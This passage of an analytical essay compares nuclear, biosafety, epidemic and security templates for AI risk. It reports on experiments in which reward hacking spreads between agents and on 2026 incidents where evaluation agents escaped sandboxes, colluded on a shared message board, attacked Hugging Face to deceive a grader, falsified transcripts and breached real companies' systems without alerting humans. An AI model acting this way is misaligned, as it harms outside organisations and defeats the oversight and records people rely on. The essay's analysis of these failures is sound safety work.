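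Deterrence has the same gap, because a threat of sabotage might stop a government from racing ahead but cannot prevent an accident that no government intended. Hatz finds that researchers usually mention other differences between AI and nuclear weapons, such as AI's speed of development and its basis in software, and Klyman and Piliero's list also omits this one. Planners who take nuclear weapons as their template will prepare for rival states and terrorists, but may leave out failures in which nobody meant any harm.

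### An international agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the leaders of OpenAI have proposed a similar agency for AI. Maas warns that a proposal like this implies a comparison without stating it. Officials who start from the IAEA will tend to think of AI as dangerous material in the hands of states, while those who start from CERN, the European physics laboratory, will tend to think of it as shared research.

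Supporters of the idea say an AI agency could copy several of the IAEA's functions: setting standards, doing technical research, promoting safe use, helping countries cooperate and carrying out inspections. Standards and research would be the easiest to copy, because they require experts and money but no scarce material. The main difficulty is speed, since an agency that takes years to agree on a standard may finish after developers have moved on to a different kind of system.

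Learning from accidents also carries over to AI, and the practice owes as much to aviation and nuclear power as to weapons inspection. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and for member states to agree on a framework within a year. One of the works in Hatz's review adds that developers should decide beforehand which events they will report. Otherwise a company can leave out an embarrassing event by deciding afterward that the event did not count.

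Only part of nuclear inspection carries over to AI. Nuclear inspectors check for missing material by comparing the amount a plant has declared with the amount they measure. An AI agency could count chips in the same way, but this method would not work for trained models, because a thief who copies a model's file leaves the original in place.

The agency could also help poorer countries use AI. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. If the agency offered access to such pools in return for inspections, the bargain would resemble the IAEA's. But the offer would be less attractive than nuclear assistance, because a government can already download a capable model without accepting any conditions.

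Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, even though the states that founded it had Hiroshima to convince them of the danger. Governments do not yet agree about the risks of AI. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. His objection is strong against an inspectorate but hardly applies to an agency that sets standards and collects accident reports. Many of the researchers in Hatz's review prefer to combine functions from several bodies, including the UN's civil aviation organisation and its climate panel.

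### Using an imperfect comparison

Hatz argues that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons miss much of the comparison's purpose. The comparison gives researchers a developed vocabulary for rivalry between states and shows them what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Researchers conclude from this that rivals will not accept a plan for AI that locks in one country's lead.

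The failed plan for international control of nuclear weapons can also widen the range of options people consider for AI. Between 1944 and 1951, senior officials seriously discussed giving up national control of the most powerful weapon in the world, which makes a similar proposal for AI harder to dismiss as unthinkable. China's lockdown also widened the options that western governments considered in 2020.

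This is a good defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, but it doesn't help planners choose between them. A planner who takes the idea of inspections from nuclear history still has to ask whether inspectors would find anything. Klyman and Piliero, for example, begin with nuclear weapons, find that AI is too widespread for the same controls, and look for agreements that restrict behaviour instead of technology. One is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of dangerous naval manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments could give similar warnings of dangerous AI incidents or of the start of a large training run.

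Even a well-chosen comparison may become outdated. Hatz found that early studies tended to look at the 1940s, when scientists were warning of a weapon that did not yet exist, while more recent ones often look at the later treaties and inspections. AI may be changing so fast that a different part of nuclear history becomes the most relevant before researchers finish studying the first.

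## Biosafety and epidemics as templates for AI risk

AI planners have taken templates from laboratory biosafety, which covers keeping a dangerous organism inside a building, and from epidemiology, which covers what happens once it spreads. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its first safety policy on biosafety in 2023 and has since replaced most of what it borrowed.

### Biosafety levels

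Laboratories in the United States use four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work at an open bench with organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as the hepatitis B virus, and adds restricted access and safety cabinets for procedures that could create a spray. Level 3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, such as tuberculosis bacteria. In these labs, air flows inward and staff enter through two sets of doors. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, and researchers wear suits with their own air supply or work through the gloves of a sealed cabinet.

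The biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the organism. In 2020, American guidance allowed laboratories to test patients' samples for the Covid-19 virus at level 2 but recommended level 3 for growing it. Staff can start at a high level for a new organism and move down as they learn more. The scheme allows for some uncertainty, but it works best when somebody has already studied the organism.

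### What Anthropic borrowed and what is left

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on this scheme. A chess program would be ASL-1, and the chatbots of 2023 were ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

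| | Biosafety levels | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has a level | Laboratories and the work done in them | Models and their safeguards | Safeguards on existing models |
| How people choose the level | Known hazard of the organism and procedure | Tests chosen in advance | A reasoned case about each dangerous ability |
| What a higher level requires | Listed equipment and practices | Listed controls | For future models, a strong argument that the risk is low |
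| If the protections are missing | The work does not go ahead | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic commits to delay only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic made these changes in stages. In October 2024 it stopped applying the term ASL to models and dropped the tests it had chosen in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to design the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, since dangerous abilities do not emerge in clear groups. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

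Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still uses the name ASL-3 for a set of current protections, mainly against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. The company found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

The promise to pause had relied on another assumption from biosafety, that a laboratory that stops working with a virus removes its own risk of a leak, whatever other laboratories do. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It still commits to delaying its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it has a significant lead, or if every competitor with a similar model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

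In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, defends the change. He points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, but concedes that people could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. The comparison with biosafety probably encouraged people to rely on those promises, since they don't expect a laboratory to relax its rules because a rival has weaker ones.

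### Measuring the hazard before the work starts

A microbiologist can look up an organism before ordering a sample, but an AI developer has to train a model to find out what it can do, and by then the hazard exists. Tests can also miss abilities, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety buffer in testing, which the company dropped in 2024 because nobody knew how to calculate the right size.

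In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. A laboratory would treat an unidentified organism in much the same way, so biosafety was still a useful guide even though the hazard was uncertain.

This template is less useful for Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the combined improvement is ninefold a year. At twice that rate, they would make two years of progress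 in one, which is a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement.

Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its S-1, the prospectus that US companies file before going public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the text. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

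Anthropic was right to allow for expected acceleration. Suppose it needed six months of results to confirm that the pace of progress had doubled. Its models would improve ninefold in that time, as much as in a normal year, before any new protections took effect. Laboratories also prepare for organisms they have not yet received, but they know which ones are coming. Zinner notes that the filing omits the names of the future models, the size of the expected acceleration and its timing.

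Outsiders cannot easily check the forecast either. The nonprofit evaluator METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even past acceleration was hard to judge. From unpublished figures in Anthropic's August risk report, METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

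### Changing hazards and software barriers

Microbes evolve, and some researchers alter them deliberately, but laboratory staff can usually tell which experiments might make an organism more dangerous. But an AI model can gain abilities without retraining when people give it better tools or instructions. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements made after training.

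AI models also help to build their successors, which no virus does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, but it does indicate how much of the laboratory's work is now done by the same models that pose the risk. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

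Airlocks and filters work whether or not anyone understands the organism they contain. The ASL-3 protections are mostly software and procedures, such as programs that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use a model without those blocks, and rewards for people who report ways around them. A level 4 laboratory does not release its viruses to the public, but Anthropic sells access to its models, so its safeguards have to separate harmful uses from harmless ones.

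Protecting the file that contains a trained model is closer to physical containment. But the May 2025 policy did not require ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, and securing the file does not restrain an agent that is already running with network access, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Biosafety's equipment lists are of little use to an AI company, but its principle that more dangerous work needs stronger protection is still useful, as is its practice of starting with strong protection when the hazard is unclear.

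### Manheim's case against the comparison

David Manheim, the forecaster who recommends consulting several reference classes, objects more broadly in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, arguing that the differences between the two risks matter more than the similarities. He compares them on three points.

Manheim first compares what pathogens and AI could attack. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and are the focus of a huge amount of research. AI could also cause harm through computer networks, courts, governments and the economy, few of which were designed to withstand it. One reader replied that pathogens can attack crops and ecosystems too. Manheim answered that those hosts have also evolved defences and change little.

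Another reader doubted that immunologists would call their field well understood. If asked whether a new vaccine would make the immune system attack the body, they would tell the developer to run laboratory tests and then trials. Manheim thought this supported his argument, because immunologists have reliable, if expensive, ways to find out. He contrasted this with AI, where nobody can verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment provides little evidence about later misuse.

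Manheim points out that measures to limit the damage from AI were mostly theoretical when he wrote, whereas biology had decades of work on laboratory accidents and an international ban on biological weapons. By his figures, the world spent tens of trillions of dollars a year on global health and, at best, a few tens of millions on managing AI risks. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure covers health care in general and the second covers only safety work, but the gap would be large on any fair count.

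Manheim also argues that laboratories and doctors know which diseases to report and to whom, while AI companies had no such standards when he wrote, and no agency to receive reports. This point is now dated, because laws in California and the European Union require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. GovAI notes that company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for both. Manheim's explanation for why scientists follow biosafety rules has held up better. He says they are protecting themselves from infection, while a careless AI researcher runs no comparable personal risk.

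The most serious reply came from a reader named Steve, who thought it made no sense to ask whether the similarities outweigh the differences. He said that he and Manheim are nearly identical to someone studying the heart and probably quite different to someone recommending films. In his view, a difference matters only if it undermines the particular point the comparison is meant to support. Manheim agreed in principle, but said that most people he had seen making this comparison were not that careful. He accepted narrow versions, for example that Covid-19 taught people to intervene early against exponential growth, but rejected the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens.

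Steve's test is better for planners, and Manheim's list helps them apply it. The number of things AI could attack matters a great deal for planning defences, but not for working out whether bad behaviour can pass from one AI agent to another.

### How cheating spreads between agents

If bad behaviour spreads like an infection, agents exposed to it should adopt it more often than unexposed agents, and then pass it to the agents they work with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About four fifths of them used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

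Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent could honestly submit a correct program and fail, stop and report the problem, or cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

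Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Live teammates wrote that record, so some of the gap could come from problems that made every agent in a team more likely to cheat. Other experiments avoided this by planting the cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, up from 44% with none. The share rose from 9% to 86% among gpt-4.1 agents and from 17% to 58% among gpt-5.6-terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites another study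 in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in every network. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

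The gap between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of contagion than the planted records. Apart from the planted cheater's neighbours, agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat, and anything that made cheating more common in later rounds would also have given more agents a cheating neighbour. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so it cannot have directly caused most of the early cases, which were about 21 of the 191 live agents in each network (11%). Many of the others may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did with an empty record. The task also mattered, since no agents cheated on the second problem Vaid gave the networks.

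### Which parts of epidemic theory carry over

Of the ideas borrowed from epidemics, exposure carries over best to AI, and a single exposure is often enough to make an agent cheat. The effect of repeated exposure fits less well. In the simplest epidemic model, every exposure has the same independent chance of causing an infection. For gpt-5.6-terra, the first accepted cheat led about 49% of the agents that would otherwise have stayed honest to cheat (1 − 0.42/0.83). At that rate, three exposures would have left about 11% of agents honest (0.83 × 0.51³), but 32% stayed honest. Some agents may have been more resistant, or some problems harder to cheat on.

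The shape of the network may also affect how cheating spreads, as it does for disease. A disease spreads more slowly when people's contacts mostly know one another, because an infected person often meets others who have already caught it. Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks of this kind and 34% in networks with random links, although Vaid's design had little power to detect such a difference.

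Early action helped, as it does in an epidemic. When one teammate had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. That fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. In the large networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

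Detection without isolation worked poorly. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. A hospital would have a similar problem if it diagnosed infectious patients correctly but left them on an open ward. Vaid did not test the obvious remedy, which is to remove rejected cheats from the record.

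The reproduction number R carries over only loosely, because the people running the system can change how contagious the same cheat is. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Unlike a virus, cheating can also depend on approval, which can even start an outbreak without a first case. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated with no example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

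Contact also works differently, because a sick person meets a limited number of people in a day, while every agent in a team can read the same file. A shared file is more like a contaminated water supply than a chain of personal contacts, so cleaning the file may do more good than tracing which agents have met. Tracing would still be easier than it was for COVID-19 in 2020, because software can log every agent that opens a file.

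Epidemics slow as people recover and become immune, which is where the formula 1 − 1/R comes from. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat showed no immunity. When they were given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Without immunity, nothing naturally stops an outbreak among agents before it reaches every agent willing to cheat.

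Agents, however, are much easier to replace than people. When fresh agents took over the new problem with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% of fresh agents who cheated when their predecessors had seen an empty record. Restarting the agents therefore removed most of the effect, as long as the shared record did not contain the cheat.

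## Security templates and the AI agent break-ins of 2026

AI companies also take templates from computer security, where planners start by asking who might do harm and what that person could access. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' systems while developers were evaluating the agents, and the break-ins showed where these templates fit and where they don't.

### Attackers, insiders and isolated models

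Developers of public models plan mostly for outside attackers who try to misuse the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such safeguards, which criminals continually try to get around. This template assumes that harmful intent comes from a user. On that assumption, a developer can safely switch off the safeguards for a test, because its own staff give all the instructions.

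A disloyal employee is a different problem, because employees already have access. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), recommends treating AI models as insiders too. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without malice. Companies already give employees individual identities, limit what they can reach and log what they do. Nadella wants such controls for models to sit outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them, and wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) made a similar comparison.

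Insider rules usually depend on accurate logs and on loyal colleagues who report suspicious behaviour. In his essay, Nadella advises companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, so his approach doesn't depend on its loyalty. But he still recommends using models to check one another, while warning that this can leave one opaque system monitoring another.

Evaluators mostly work from the template of a single model in a sealed laboratory. They assume that the sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) will contain the agent, that each agent works alone, and that the score measures what one agent can do.

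### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but many could install software from the same internal library.

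METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents turned this library into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of these agents were stuck. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

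Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Instead, they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the grader worked. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records.

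Some agents sacrificed their own chances to help the rest. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot learn from the grading. But it could use the board to get information about the grader to the others after it had finished. Agents with little time left volunteered for these experiments, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One went on anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this was manipulative. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. One of them reasoned that reporting exposed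 passwords was not its task.

The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it misled them.

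### What OpenAI had already seen

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour to May. On 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get past the network controls and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to a group of agents that were using the software library as a message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy traffic brought the library down, and investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used and withdrew the password they shared. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board.

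These repairs did less against a model that had learned the behaviour than they would have done against an outside attacker, who has to start again after losing a stolen password. OpenAI had trained the main model behind the attack while the earlier board existed, and later found that unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to that model. Other staff had seen the agents' messages, but the managers responsible for security incidents had not understood why the messages mattered.

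Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had shut the agents out by 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and learned that they had already been cancelled.

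| Planning assumption | Outcome in July 2026 | Earlier warning at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | Failed | Agents got online in May |
| Each agent works alone | Failed | Agents left one another notes from 12 May |
| An agent gives up on an impossible task | Failed | An impossible task led to the attempt of 8 May |
| Staff recognise a dangerous run and stop it | Failed until 19 July | Staff let a run continue on 27 June |
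| Tests do not affect OpenAI's customers | Held, according to OpenAI | None needed |
| Investigators can reconstruct events from the records | Mostly held | Not reported |

The assumption about records barely held. Agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and had done so in at least 96 of the transcripts METR reviewed (about 7%). All the cases METR found were small tests aimed at the imagined grader. The agents rarely tried to hide anything from people, which helped the investigation.

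### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. A search of 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside company, Irregular. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. They stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

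The models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into several accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.

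In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real network made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

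Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic also conceded that it had made overly strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. The research model stopped partly by luck, since it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode.

| Planning assumption | Outcome | Earlier warning |
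|---|---|---|
| The exercise has no internet connection | Failed | The January incident, which nobody noticed until August |
| A model stops once it has evidence that its target is real | Failed for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, held for the research model | Anthropic had described milder recklessness in earlier models |
| Written reasoning shows what a model believes | Unreliable for Mythos 5 | Researchers knew that models leave things out of their reasoning |
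| Agents do not coordinate or hide evidence | Held in all four incidents | None needed |

The safeguards on Anthropic's public models might also have stopped the incidents. In later tests, the filters used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three that Anthropic had studied in depth. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it treated the network as simulated based on that reasoning.

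Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of how they would behave on a real network.

### Misconfiguration or a new kind of failure

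Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos considers the incidents familiar. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he calls the OpenAI case more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argues that security basics from the past three decades still decide the outcome. Much evidence supports this. OpenAI let many agents share a password, and its staff allowed a suspicious run to continue. Anthropic relied on an outside company's sandbox that was connected to the internet, and believes the incidents would not have happened if the sandbox had been isolated as intended.

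Others who dealt with the attack were more surprised. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes it as different from anything the company had handled before because an autonomous system of AI agents carried it out from beginning to end. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack surprised her too.

A misconfiguration explains how an agent got out but not what it did next, so better isolation cannot be the whole answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own exercise. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

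Anthropic maintains that its incidents were not a new kind of misalignment, and its earlier observations support this. But the failure was new in the sense that no existing plan covered it. Anthropic's evaluators had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

There is a stronger case that the OpenAI incident was new. Reward hacking is at least a decade old, but hundreds of agents had not previously pooled their work to attack another company. Researchers had already identified parts of the danger. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report that listed collusion between agents as a risk, and a 2024 study in which teams of agents exploited unknown software flaws much more often than single agents did. OpenAI says its network controls were meant to prevent unauthorised connections to the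 outside and to show which model had made them. Its description doesn't mention messages between agents. But some OpenAI staff had seen the message board by the end of June, so the later attack resulted from a failure to act on a known problem as well as a failure to foresee one.

Nadella's insider template would have helped at OpenAI. Separate identities would have made each agent easier to trace, and tighter limits on the software library would have given the agents less to work with. But Nadella was writing three months after the attack and could choose principles that fitted it.

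The comparison with employees also understates the problem. A company rarely has to worry that most of its staff will join a conspiracy within hours, but about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, so a weakness in one was likely to be present in hundreds. Nadella's advice not to depend on a single model addresses part of this. But the other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also joined in, so using two models from the same developer was not enough.

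### Why a team can be less careful than its members

OpenAI had not set up its agents as a team, but many companies do, and they may assume that a team will be about as safe as the model it is built from. Vaid's experiments had shown that cheating can spread between agents that see one another's work. Srinivasan and colleagues studied a less obvious failure, in which no agent sets out to cheat but none takes responsibility for the result.

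The researchers gave the same assignment to a single agent and to a team made up of a manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times. The manager divided the work into eight parts. In the basic version, the programmers could not message one another.

One assignment was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least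 $1,445 ((27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100). A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the cases.

The other programming assignment was to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. The most popular articles were mostly false, so agents had to trade off accuracy against views.

| Model | Team's sepsis detection compared with one agent | Team's avoidance of misinformation compared with one agent |
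|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the sepsis assignment and the smallest on the news assignment. An evaluator who tested only single agents could not have predicted either result, and one who tested teams only on the news assignment would have badly underestimated the problem on the sepsis assignment.

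The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it was missing patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. This can be a side effect of training agents to obediently stay within their assigned task.

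Across all five models, a single agent detected 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, which would mean these three behaviours explain 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours was given each run's outcome before it read the transcripts, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news assignment, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

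The experiments on remedies are more convincing because the researchers themselves decided how to organise each team. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis assignment but was unreliable overall. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised sepsis detection by 26 points compared with an ordinary team. When the manager instead wrote a document of safety requirements, detection rose by 15 points, apparently because agents made more cautious decisions rather than because they tested more.

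Doing both worked best and raised detection by 32 points. On the news assignment, it brought teams to within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which was still 8 points behind. The researchers also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write proposals for ten consulting assignments, in which some clients wanted help with things like evading sanctions. For Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than a single agent's. Most of the other models had smaller gaps between teams and single agents to begin with.

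Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they treated a single agent's choice as the right balance between safety and cost, which a hospital with a fixed budget might dispute. Their remedy also requires a developer to know that its agents are working as a team. OpenAI thought its agents were working alone, so it could not have appointed a safety lead for them, but it could have tested beforehand how they behaved when they could communicate.

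## Detecting that a template no longer fits

OpenAI staff found agents using an unauthorised message board but let the evaluation continue. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. Similarly, in early 2020, scientists published evidence against pandemic planning assumptions weeks before governments acted on it. The table gives the dates for three assumptions in the UK's response.

| Assumption | First published evidence against it | UK policy changed | Delay |
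|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop the spread | Second half of February: China's daily new cases fell steeply without a vaccine | 16 March (advice to keep apart) and 23 March (order to stay at home) | Two to five weeks |
| People infect others mainly when ill | 30 January: a report on a cluster in Germany | 16 March (healthy people quarantine with a sick member of their household) | 46 days |
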